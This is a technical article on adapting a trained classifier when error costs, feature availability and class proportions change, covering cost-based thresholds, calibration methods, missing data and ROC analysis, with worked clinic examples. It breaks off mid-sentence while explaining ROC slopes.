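# Reusing a trained classifier when available features and error costs change

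## What a trained classifier takes for granted about its use

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past examples, that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to separate legitimate card payments from fraudulent ones, and a hospital might use one to separate patients who have a disease from those who don't. The people who build a classifier start from records that each contain some *features* (such as age, blood pressure or a lab result) and a *label*, which is the known true class. A learning algorithm fits a pattern that links the features to the label, and the trained classifier then uses that pattern to classify new cases for which only the features are available.

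Using a trained classifier rests on assumptions that are not visible in the finished model. The features have to be available at an acceptable price, errors have to matter about as much as they did in training, and the classes have to occur in roughly the same proportions. But a clinic may lack the machine that produced one of the features, or a missed case may do ten times the harm of a false alarm when the developers weighted the two equally. Whoever inherits the model has to work out which of these conditions changed and how to adapt without starting again.

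### Scores, thresholds and the cost of a mistake

Most classifiers give each case a numerical *score*, and a person or a default setting picks a *threshold*. Cases that score at or above the threshold count as positive, and the rest as negative. By convention, "positive" means the thing people are looking for, such as illness or fraud. Ideally the score is the probability that the case is positive. A model has good *calibration* when its scores match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class, tend to rank cases correctly but give them scores much too close to 0 or 1.

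A two-class classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a healthy person classified as ill, and a *false negative* is an ill person classified as healthy. The loss from one such error is its *misclassification cost*. A *cost matrix* lists this loss for every combination of predicted and actual class, usually with zeros where the two agree. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. Costs can be measured in money, but also in wasted time or the severity of an illness.

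Given a probability for each class and a cost matrix, the best prediction is the one with the lowest *expected cost*, meaning the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If $C(i,j)$ is the cost of predicting class $i$ when the truth is class $j$, then the expected cost of predicting $i$ for a case $x$ is

$$L(x,i)=\sum_j P(j\mid x)\,C(i,j)$$

Suppose a patient has a well-calibrated score of 0.3 for illness, a false negative costs 10, and a false positive costs 1. Calling her healthy has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while calling her ill has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The cheaper decision is therefore to treat her as ill, even though she is probably healthy. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The score at which the decision changes depends only on the cost matrix.

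People often train a classifier without specifying a cost matrix, but its decisions still imply one. Turney notes in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* that the ordinary error rate is the average cost under a matrix that assigns 1 to every mistake and 0 to every correct answer. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which Elkan points out amounts to using a decision threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes. A two-class classifier trained for accuracy therefore has a cost ratio of 1 built into its decisions, whether or not anyone would have chosen that ratio.

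It is also easy to write the costs down incorrectly. Elkan examines the German credit data, a well-known set of loan records with a cost matrix that assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But when a bank refuses an applicant, its cash position is the same whatever that applicant would have done, so the two entries for a refusal should be equal. The matrix mixes a real loss with a missed profit, measured from different baselines. Elkan checks it on two groups of four customers. In one group, the bank lends to one good and one bad applicant and refuses one of each, which leaves it 4 down. In the other, it lends to four people who all repay, which leaves it 4 up. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

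This mistake is harmless within any single group of applicants because it adds the same amount to every lending policy. But it distorts comparisons between groups with different shares of good borrowers, and people make such comparisons when they move a model from one place to another.

### What a feature costs

A feature's *acquisition cost* (called "test cost" in older papers) is the price of obtaining its value for one case. When Turney wrote *Cost-Sensitive Classification* in 1995, some algorithms already accounted for the cost of tests and others for the cost of errors, but he found very little work that considered both. His standard example was a doctor deciding which tests to order and when to stop.

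Feature costs and error costs should be considered together, because whether a feature is worth its price depends on what errors cost. If a test costs $10 and the worst possible error costs $5, there is no point in doing the test, however accurate it is. If the error costs $10,000, even a fairly uninformative test may be worth doing. A model trained on a fixed table of features doesn't consider whether each feature is worth its price, because whoever chose the columns already settled that, perhaps without noticing.

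The cost of a test can vary from case to case. Turney works through a small decision tree, a model in which each test result determines the next test. The first test costs $5 and gives its result immediately. The second goes to a laboratory and takes a day, so the doctor has to order everything that might be needed further down that branch: $7 for the test itself, $10 for another that this patient turns out not to need, and $8 for a third, reduced from $10 because the laboratory already has the blood. The tree then misclassifies the patient, which adds a $50 penalty and brings the total to $80. Turney's later survey adds cases where the cost depends on the label that the test is meant to reveal. For example, an exercise stress test can cause heart failure in a patient with heart disease. The survey also lists other kinds of cost, including computer time and the expert who supplies labels.

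Adding up the two kinds of cost gives the *joint cost*. Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Test cost and misclassification cost trade-off using reframing*, define it for a single case as

$$JC=\alpha\cdot MC+(1-\alpha)\cdot TC$$

where $MC$ is the misclassification cost, $TC$ is the total price of the features used, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on errors. They illustrate the idea (with the plain sum, which ranks the options just as $\alpha=0.5$ does) on the iris data, a classic set of flower measurements with four features and three species. For one flower, a model that buys two features for 5 names the wrong species, at a cost of 20, and so comes to 25. Another buys all four features for 20 and gets the species right, so it comes to 20. The thrifty model is the dearer one. With a milder penalty for that mistake, anything under 15, the order would reverse.

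The weight $\alpha$ is straightforward only if both costs are on one scale. Turney assumed that they were, and *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) keeps the assumption while noting that a more general model would need a utility function to combine them. Two costs in dollars are easy to combine, but if a scan is measured in dollars and a missed tumour in months of life, somebody has to set an exchange rate, and $\alpha$ is one place where that can be done without stating it.

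### The operating context, and what can change in it

These costs depend on where the model is used, not on the model itself. Together with the features available there and the frequency of each class, they make up the *operating context*. *Reframing in context* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Usó and colleagues, 2016) defines a context more broadly, as a list of values that summarise outside circumstances affecting the data, the costs or even the task. For a model that forecasts sales, the city and the temperature would count. The paper focuses on preparing one model in advance for a whole range of contexts, which it calls *reframing*, instead of retraining for each new one. Most earlier work on this had dealt with class proportions and error costs. *Model Reframing by Feature Context Change* (Maguedong Djoumessi, 2013) extended it to the inputs, with the example of a hospital that describes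 its patients by different features from one year to the next.

Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo calculate that specifying the costs in a context takes only $m+c(c-1)-1$ numbers for a problem with $m$ features and $c$ classes. With two features and two classes, the three numbers are the cost of each feature and the cost of a false negative, all relative to the cost of a false positive.

Suppose a hospital takes over a model from another hospital. One of the lab tests may be unavailable there or unsafe for some patients, or it may cost more, perhaps only for some patients, depending on their insurance. These changes in *availability* and *price* don't affect the disease or the evidence that the remaining features carry about it. A change in *error costs* is even milder. If a missed case does more harm at the second hospital, each patient's probability of illness stays the same, and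 only the decision based on it should change.

A trained classifier's scores also depend on the class proportions staying the same. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, imagines a classifier for lung X-rays in use when a pandemic makes a pneumonia virus much more common. The same shadow on an X-ray is now more likely to mean infection because more people are infected, so the old scores are too low. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call this *prior probability shift* (newer papers often say label shift). The class frequencies $P(y)$ change, while $P(x\mid y)$, the distribution of the features within each class, does not. They tie it to problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms, which is why the assumption is often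 believable in medicine. As long as it holds, the error in the old scores is predictable, and Bayes' rule can correct it.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases $P(x)$ changes, say because the new hospital sees older patients, but $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label for a patient with given features, stays the same.

All of this assumes that the relation between features and label stays the same. If the virus also mutated and left fainter marks on the lungs, infected people's X-rays would no longer look like those the model learned from, and knowing the new prevalence would not correct the scores. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in this relation *concept shift* and rate it the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled. They considered the problem impossible to solve when the class proportions change at the same time. The first step is therefore to determine whether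 the context or the relation has changed, though the literature does not always help. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including two within a single paper.

### Why a value is missing

A test result may be missing from a patient's record because the hospital does not offer the test, because nobody wanted to pay for it, or because somebody forgot to write the result down. These blanks look alike but can carry different information. The *missingness mechanism* is the process that decides which values are missing, and the main question is whether it depends on the values themselves. The standard classification of these mechanisms goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examines when an analyst can safely ignore the mechanism.

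Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to anything about the patient, recorded or not. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, give the example of a blood sample that the laboratory loses or damages. The patients who have results are then a random sample of all patients.

*Missing at random* is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the chance that a value is missing may depend on the patient only through recorded information. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, simulated 100,000 people whose blood pressure was missing for 80% of the young without heart disease and for only 10% of the elderly with it. The recorded pressures tend to be higher than the missing ones because doctors measure the old and the ill more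 often. But among people of the same age and heart-disease status, recorded and missing pressures have the same distribution. Because age and heart disease are recorded, an analyst can allow for them.

A value is *missing not at random* if the chance that it is missing still depends on the value itself after accounting for everything on record. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lactate, a blood measurement that a clinician may skip because she expects it to be normal. If her expectations are usually right, the missing values will be mostly normal, so a missing value is itself evidence about the patient.

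Let $m$ denote which values are missing, $x_{obs}$ the recorded values, and $x_{mis}$ the missing values. In general, the probability of $m$ is $P(m\mid x_{obs},x_{mis})$. It reduces to $P(m\mid x_{obs})$ when values are missing at random, and to $P(m)$ when they are missing completely at random.

The same behaviour by the same doctors can fall on either side of the line. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, take a ward where sicker patients get more tests. If the records fully capture how sick each patient is, the gaps are at random; if they don't, the gaps are not at random. Even the lactate example would change sides if the clinician's expectation came entirely from numbers in the chart. And no statistical test can settle which side a dataset is on, as both Austin and colleagues and Bhaskaran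 and Smeeth stress, because the comparison would need the very values that nobody has. It takes someone who knows how the clinic works. (It also pays to check what an author means by the terms. Digitale and colleagues count some gaps that depend on recorded features as "completely at random", where the usual definition would not.)

### Two tests, one of them free

Suppose a clinic screens people for an illness that 20% of them have, and it has two tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative.

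| | Price per person | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Test 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The unit is the cost of one false positive, so test 2 costs 0.25 units. Joint cost is the sum of error costs and test fees. The cost of a false negative varies between contexts. It would be 1 for a model trained on accuracy, and 10 where a false negative does ten times the harm of a false positive.

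The two tests are independent given the illness. Among ill people, the result of test 1 doesn't help predict the result of test 2, and the same is true among healthy people. Real tests often aren't independent in this way, because two tests that respond to the same symptom tend to fail on the same patients.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of illness for each pair of results. Take someone who is negative on test 1 and positive on test 2. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are ill; test 1 misses 40 of these, and test 2 catches 36 of the 40. Of the 800 healthy people, 560 are negative on test 1, and 56 of those are falsely positive on test 2. So 92 people have this pair of results and 36 of them are ill:

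$$P(\text{ill}\mid -+)=\frac{0.2\times0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.7\times0.1}=\frac{0.036}{0.092}\approx0.391$$

The other rows come out the same way.

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Share of people | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.168 | 0.857 |
| + | − | 0.232 | 0.069 |
| − | + | 0.092 | 0.391 |
| − | − | 0.508 | 0.008 |

A classifier that used the last column as its scores would be perfectly calibrated, and no model could predict better from these two tests. Any problems that arise when the clinic's circumstances change are therefore due to that change rather than to poor training.

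Test 2 results can also be missing in any of the ways described above. If the machine breaks down on random days, the results are missing completely at random. If staff order the test only after a positive test 1, they are missing at random, because the test 1 result is recorded. But if a nurse skips test 2 for people who look well and doesn't record how they looked, those people are less likely to be ill than others with the same test 1 result, and the missing test 2 result is the only sign of this in the record.

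## Changing the decision rule when error costs change

When only the costs of errors change, a model's scores stay as good as they were, so only the threshold has to change. Its new value can be calculated with a little algebra.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is positive, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Calling the case positive has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive. Calling it negative has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, where $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative. Positive is the better call when

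$$(1-p)\,C_{FP}\le p\,C_{FN}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^*=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Equal costs give 1/2, the value that standard classifiers use by default. A cost ratio of 10 gives 1/11, or about 0.091.

Correct decisions can cost something too, since an ill patient who gets treatment still needs drugs and a bed. Elkan gives the general form. With $C(i,j)$ again the cost of predicting $i$ when the truth is $j$, and 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the threshold is

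$$p^*=\frac{C(1,0)-C(0,0)}{\bigl(C(1,0)-C(0,0)\bigr)+\bigl(C(0,1)-C(1,1)\bigr)}$$

Each difference is the extra cost of misclassifying a person of a given true class. If missing an ill patient costs 10 but treating her correctly costs 2, the mistake adds only 8, and the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/9. Ling and Sheng (2008) conclude in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to one column of the cost matrix never changes a decision, because it raises the cost of every possible prediction for that class equally.

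The formula assumes that a wrong decision always costs more than the right one. If treating a healthy person cost less than leaving them untreated, the best policy would be to treat everyone without using a classifier.

### The clinic at a cost ratio of 10

This example assumes that everyone at the clinic with two tests gets both. The fee for test 2 is then the same under every decision rule, so the costs below exclude it.

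| Test 1, test 2 | Probability of illness | Ill (share of everyone) | Healthy (share of everyone) | Decision at 0.5 | Decision at 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.857 | 0.144 | 0.024 | positive | positive |
| − + | 0.391 | 0.036 | 0.056 | negative | positive |
| + − | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.216 | negative | negative |
| − − | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.504 | negative | negative |

At equal costs, the threshold of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.024 and a false negative rate of 0.056 across all people tested, for an expected cost of 0.080 per person. If a false negative costs 10 and the clinic keeps the old threshold, the expected cost is 0.024 + 10 × 0.056 = 0.584. Moving the threshold to 1/11 changes the decision only for people who are negative on test 1 and positive on test 2. Out of 1,000 people, the clinic raises 56 more false alarms and finds 36 more ill people. The expected cost falls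 by more than half, to 0.080 + 10 × 0.020 = 0.28, without retraining the classifier.

The clinic doesn't need a precise cost ratio, because any ratio between about 1.6 and 13.5 leads to the same four decisions. A model with many distinct scores requires a more precise ratio. If nobody can give even a rough ratio, the clinic needs other tools, such as ROC curves, which show a model's errors at every threshold.

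The clinic cannot change the threshold this way if the model outputs only labels. At its built-in threshold of 0.5, the model gives three of the four groups the same "negative" label. About 6.7% of the people with that label are ill, which is below 1/11, so the lowest-cost choice is to treat them all as negative. Following the labels costs 0.584, compared with 0.8 for calling everyone positive and 2 for calling everyone negative. The clinic cannot reduce that cost further without the scores or the test results behind them, so it should ask for scores before it adopts someone else's model.

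### Why the scores have to be right

A threshold of 1/11 works as intended only if one in eleven people with a score of 1/11 is ill. Suppose the model gives the − + group a score of 0.08 instead of 0.39. The ranking of the four groups stays the same, so a measure that depends only on ranking would not change, and neither would accuracy at the old threshold of 0.5. But 0.08 is below 1/11 (about 0.091), so the clinic sends these people home, and the cost returns to 0.584.

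Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive a price for this kind of error. If a wrong score puts a person on the wrong side of the threshold, the expected loss is

$$(C_{FP}+C_{FN})\,\lvert c-p^*\rvert$$

where $c$ is the true frequency of illness among people with that score. If the score is wrong but on the correct side, the loss is zero. For the − + group this gives 11 × (0.391 − 0.091) ≈ 3.3 per person. The group is 9.2% of everyone, so the average loss is 0.304, exactly the gap between 0.28 and 0.584.

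A badly calibrated model is sometimes harmless. If it scored the + + group at 0.99 instead of 0.857, nobody's treatment would change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that a model may only need good calibration in a band around the threshold. But the band has to cover every threshold the model might plausibly need, and a clinic whose error costs have changed once should probably allow for further changes.

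Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that recalibrating the scores and then applying the cost threshold is the best possible use of the scores, though not necessarily of the features. For example, a model that only counts positive tests would give everyone with exactly one positive result the same score, 0.16, and the calibration would be perfect because 16% of them are ill. At equal costs, this model does as well as the full one, at 0.080. At a cost ratio of 10, it classifies the whole group as positive, including the 232 people in every 1,000 whose risk is only 0.069, and its cost is 0.336 instead of the full model's 0.28. No adjustment of the scores can separate people who share a score. The paper's term for this spread of true probabilities within one score is *grouping loss*.

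To compare the two kinds of loss in practice, Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied six pre-trained language models to 14 hate-speech datasets, with cost thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration closely matched the actual gain from recalibration ($r^2=0.88$), while the usual summary measures of calibration barely predicted it. Elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, one of the simplest. Retraining part of the model, or training a second model on the inputs and the old score, produced larger gains but took up to about ten million times as much computing.

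### Repairing the scores

The two best-known recalibration methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both need labelled cases that were not used in training, preferably from the place where the model will be used.

John Platt introduced *Platt scaling* in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are not probabilities at all. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the held-out cases and record each score $s$ with the true label.
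2. Fit an S-shaped curve, $\hat p=1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, choosing $a$ and $b$ so that the observed labels are as probable as possible.
3. Pass every new score through the curve and compare the result with $p^*$.

The method estimates only two numbers, so a fairly small sample can be enough. But it can only correct distortions that an S-shaped curve describes, and the clinic's distortion isn't one of them. The − + group has a score of 0.08, close to the 0.069 of the much larger and mostly healthy + − group, and a smooth curve has to treat the two almost alike. When the curve is fitted to the raw scores of a large sample, it raises the − + group only to about 0.081, which is still below 1/11, so the cost stays at 0.584.

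*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability:

1. Sort the held-out cases by score and give each the value 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Cases with the same score share their average.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up the list, pool the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.
4. Give each new case the value that belongs to its score.

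For example, six cases in order of score might have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third cases are in the wrong order, so the method pools them at 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth case's 0, so it pools all three at 1/3, and the final values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. A weakness of the method is that the top two cases now have a probability of 1 on the evidence of two people. The method works very well in the clinic, where 92 of 1,000 held-out people have the score 0.08. Of those 92, 36 are ill, so their new score is 0.391 and the cost returns to 0.28.

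Another option is to leave bad scores alone and look for the threshold that works best with them. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayesian classifiers, whose scores are too extreme but usually in the right order. Ling and Sheng describe a version called Empirical Thresholding, which uses cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data) to find the threshold with the lowest cost. The Python library scikit-learn provides TunedThresholdClassifierCV for this purpose, with an example using the German credit data. In the clinic, any threshold between 0.069 and 0.08 would bring the cost back to 0.28.

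As long as the true frequency rises with the score, this search works as well as recalibration and needs about as much labelled data. However, the clinic would have to repeat the search each time its costs changed, whereas recalibrated scores work with any cost ratio.

### When the class proportions change too

A model's scores can also be wrong because the disease has become more or less common. If the features within each class look the same as before, there is an exact correction that needs no labelled cases. Let $b$ be the old share of positives and $b'$ the new one. A score $p$ that was correct before becomes

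$$p'=\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0},\qquad r_1=\frac{b'}{b},\quad r_0=\frac{1-b'}{1-b}$$

Elkan proves an equivalent formula from Bayes' rule. We don't know how typical these features are of each class, but the formula only needs the ratio between the two classes, which can be calculated from the old score.

Suppose an outbreak raises the share of ill people at the clinic from 20% to 30%. The + − group's probability of illness rises from 0.069 to 0.113, which is above the threshold of 1/11. The clinic's expected cost per person is 0.37 if it keeps using the old scores and 0.319 if it corrects them. It could get the same result as correcting them by keeping the old scores and lowering the threshold, because class proportions and error costs are interchangeable here. The odds of illness have risen by a factor of 1.71, which affects decisions in the same way as raising the cost ratio from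 10 to 17.1.

The clinic might not know that the new share is 30%, but it can estimate it from new patients who are still undiagnosed. It averages the old scores over these patients, takes that average as the new share, corrects the scores with it, and repeats the process until the estimate settles. In a large sample, the first average here is 26%, the next is 29%, and the estimate settles at 30%. This estimate depends heavily on the old scores being well calibrated and on the illness itself not having changed.

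### One threshold carried to new workloads

*A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas in software testing. Companies that develop large databases run automated tests after every code change. Some failures are *flaky*, meaning that the same test passes when rerun. These failures usually result from a temporary condition such as a slow disk. Others are persistent and indicate a real bug. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a system that estimates the probability that a failure is flaky, then either reruns the test or sends the failure to a developer.

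They set the cost of rerunning a persistent failure at 1, the cost of sending a flaky failure to a developer at 8, and the overhead of any rerun at 0.15. Since even a correct rerun has a cost, the threshold must be calculated from the full cost matrix, which gives (1 + 0.15)/(1 + 8) ≈ 0.128. They did not retune this threshold for new conditions.

The main dataset comes from a simulator and contains 3,680 failures, of which 462 are flaky. In the simplest comparison, the model learned from the earliest 60% of the failures, the next 20% served for calibration, and the last 20% for testing. In others, the model moved to new workloads or to a different version of the database. The table gives the total decision cost on the test data, always at the threshold of 0.128. (The test sets differ in size, so costs are only comparable within a row.)

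| Change of conditions | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Method chosen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier to later failures | 765.4 | 538.4 | 496.9 | 496.9 |
| New workloads | 1,224.5 | 869.5 | 870.5 | 839.3 |
| Version 7 to version 8 | 1,244.9 | 1,153.9 | 875.5 | 875.5 |
| Version 8 to version 7.5 | 1,290.5 | 930.6 | 998.8 | 930.5 |

The last column shows the study's own procedure, which chooses a calibration method by its decision cost on labelled data from the old conditions and needs only unlabelled data from the new ones. It was at or close to the best in every row, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression each did badly in one row. Calibration mattered more than the type of model. Without calibration, all eight model types that Zhu and colleagues tried had costs between 756 and 767 in the first comparison. After isotonic regression, plain logistic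 regression had the lowest cost, even though some other models ranked the failures better.

The drop in cost from 765 to 497 overstates the benefit of calibration. The uncalibrated scores were so inflated that the model was in effect rerunning all 736 failures in the test set, which costs 765.4 (736 × 0.15 in overhead plus 655 for the persistent failures). Sending all 736 to developers would have cost 648 (81 × 8), so calibration saved about 23% compared with a policy that needs no model.

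The saving from isotonic regression also depends on the error costs. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the cost of a missed flaky failure, isotonic regression lowered the total only from 765.4 to 757.1, because nearly every failure was then worth rerunning. When they instead halved the original cost, the total fell from 698.4 to 305.9, but sending every failure to developers would have cost only 324.

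They also tested the approach on real data from 36 public software projects. Platt scaling reduced the cost from 728.8 to 606.9, and beta calibration, a more flexible related method, reduced it to 589.5. This supports the simulated results, but only 3,953 of the 36,241 failures could serve as test cases because nobody had rerun the others, and the failures that developers choose to rerun are probably not typical.

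### Building the costs into training instead

A developer who can retrain the model has another option, which is to change the training data so that the default threshold of 0.5 becomes the right one. Elkan works out by how much. To make 0.5 do the work of $p^*$, multiply the number of negative examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

using the simple costs. For the clinic this is 1/10. Of 1,000 training records, it would keep all 200 ill people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. The − + group would then contain 36 ill people and 5.6 healthy ones, and its score would be 0.87. The + − group would have 16 and 21.6, and its score would be 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the decisions are the same as before, and the cost is again 0.28.

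The developer can do this by discarding negatives (*undersampling*), duplicating positives (*oversampling*) or giving each example a weight. These methods are equivalent in theory, but undersampling the clinic's data would throw away 720 records, and Ling and Sheng report that duplicating examples makes a model more likely to memorise them.

Whatever the method, the new scores are no longer probabilities of illness in the real population. Elkan also doubts that the retraining achieves much. In a Bayesian classifier, it only changes the estimated class frequencies. In a decision tree, it has little effect on how the tree grows, though it can matter for pruning, where a standard algorithm may reduce the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class. He advises training on the data as they are and accounting for the costs when making decisions.

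Later evidence mostly supports him. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) compared the approaches on nine real datasets and found that the decision rule generally mattered more than whether training took costs into account.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that weighting a class during training can do harm. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays and on standard sets of everyday images, with one class weighted at 99 to 1. They also trained the same networks without weights and applied the 99 to 1 weighting afterwards, by adjusting the predictions. Averaged over five runs, adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every application, even though weighted training tries to minimise that loss. When pneumonia was the weighted class, the loss was 0.749 instead of 0.805, about 7% lower,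 and for the image tasks it was 15% to 27% lower. Final decisions, scored with the same weights, usually improved by less. They were about 6% better when pneumonia was the weighted class and at most 1% better for the image tasks, and for two of the four chest conditions they did not improve on average.

Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce the reward for learning fine distinctions. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% chance, so the model gains little by telling the two apart. The adjustment after training is still essential, because unweighted training without it did worse than weighted training.

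Resampling can worsen calibration. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured calibration on five public datasets by sorting cases into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Without resampling, the average gap was 0.052. Weighting the classes raised it to 0.058, SMOTE, which creates new positive cases by interpolating between real ones, raised it to 0.061, and undersampling raised it to 0.186. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this increase mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases. But the control experiment used a sample that was equally small and equally balanced, so the changed class proportions could equally be responsible.

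Recalibration after SMOTE reduced the gap to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression. The formula for new class proportions slightly widened the gap, from 0.090 to 0.096, in the models Liu tried it on. This is probably because the formula assumes that the positive class looks the same, and SMOTE's invented cases change what it looks like. Liu did not recalibrate any model trained on the original data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether SMOTE was worth using.

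Moving the threshold should be the default for someone reusing a model, because it needs no training data and each new change in costs takes only one line of arithmetic. Retraining with weights makes more sense when the learning algorithm produces only labels or ignores a rare class entirely. In theory, weights can also help when the model is too simple to fit the true probabilities everywhere, because they can shift its errors away from the threshold that matters. If weights aren't possible, undersampling is reasonable when negatives are so plentiful that discarding some does little harm, provided the scores are recalibrated if anyone intends to read them as probabilities.

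### Costs that differ by case, and more than two classes

So far, every false negative has cost the same. In card fraud it plainly doesn't, because the bank loses whatever the thief spends. Elkan's example assigns a gain of $20 to refusing a fraudulent payment, since this may prevent further fraud, and a loss of $20 to refusing an honest one. Approving a payment of $x$ dollars loses $x$ if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of $x$ if it is honest. The bank should then refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

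$$p^*(x)=\frac{20+0.02x}{40+1.02x}$$

The threshold is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. The bank should therefore approve a $10 payment that has a 35% chance of being fraudulent and refuse a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance. It can use the same model for both, as long as the scores are well calibrated across the range of these thresholds.

The bank knows the amount when it decides. But Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a note to a data-mining newsletter, that in many applications the cost of an error is as unknown as the class, so the user has to estimate both for each case.

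Sometimes there is no amount to look up. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose deriving costs from how much human labellers agree. If all ten labellers call a comment toxic, a model that labels it non-toxic has made a clear mistake, but if they split six to four, either answer is defensible. Their formula makes an error on the unanimous comment about seven times as costly as an error on the split one. On a large set of online comments, one simple model had an error rate of 5.3%, but its errors accounted for only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most of them were on comments that people also disagreed about. These costs are useful for judging a model, but they measure how clear a case is, not how much harm an error would do, and a borderline threat can do more harm than an obvious insult. Kang and Mussmann also tried using the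 costs in training, through weights, resampling and direct prediction of the costs, with inconsistent benefits.

With more than two classes, no single threshold exists, but the principle of lowest expected cost still applies, and *Of Dice and Games* (2024) states it for any number of classes. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of being healthy, a 30% chance of a mild infection and a 10% chance of a severe one, and the costs are as follows:

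| Decision | Healthy | Mild | Severe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Treat as mild | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Treat as severe | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |

The best decision is to treat her for a mild infection, although she is twice as likely to be healthy. If the cost of a mistake depended only on the true class, the doctor could multiply each class's probability by its weight and choose the class with the largest result. Here the cost also depends on which wrong decision the doctor makes, so the doctor has to work out every row.

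Calibration also gets harder, because several probabilities now have to be right at once. A common workaround is to recalibrate each class against all the others and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Before calibrating, it helps to check the cost matrix for redundant rows. Elkan notes that there is never a reason to choose a decision that costs at least as much as another whatever the true class.

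## Choosing a model and threshold before the costs are known

The threshold formula requires a cost ratio, but people often have to choose a model before they know the ratio. A hospital group might buy one model for twenty clinics with different error costs, or a bank might choose a fraud detector knowing that its losses will change from month to month. They can still rule out some models and thresholds whatever the costs are, and work out how much the choice among the rest depends on the costs.

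### The ROC curve and its hull

The *true positive rate* is another name for sensitivity, and the *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people that a model calls positive. A *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) plots the first against the second for every possible threshold. The clinic's full model, which uses both tests, has four distinct scores, and this gives its curve five points:

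| Groups called positive | False positive rate | True positive rate | Cheapest when the cost ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | below 0.17 |
| + + | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.17 to 1.6 |
| + + and − + | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.6 to 13.5 |
| all except − − | 0.37 | 0.98 | 13.5 to 126 |
| all | 1 | 1 | above 126 |

Each rate is a share of one class, so the curve stays the same when the illness becomes more common, provided that ill and healthy people still produce the same test results as before. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this to separate a model's performance from the costs, which they then bring back as a slope. With $TPR$ and $FPR$ for the two rates, the expected cost per person is

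$$P(\text{ill})\,(1-TPR)\,C_{FN}+P(\text{healthy})\,FPR\,C_{FP}$$

and two points on the chart have the same expected cost when the line through them has the slope

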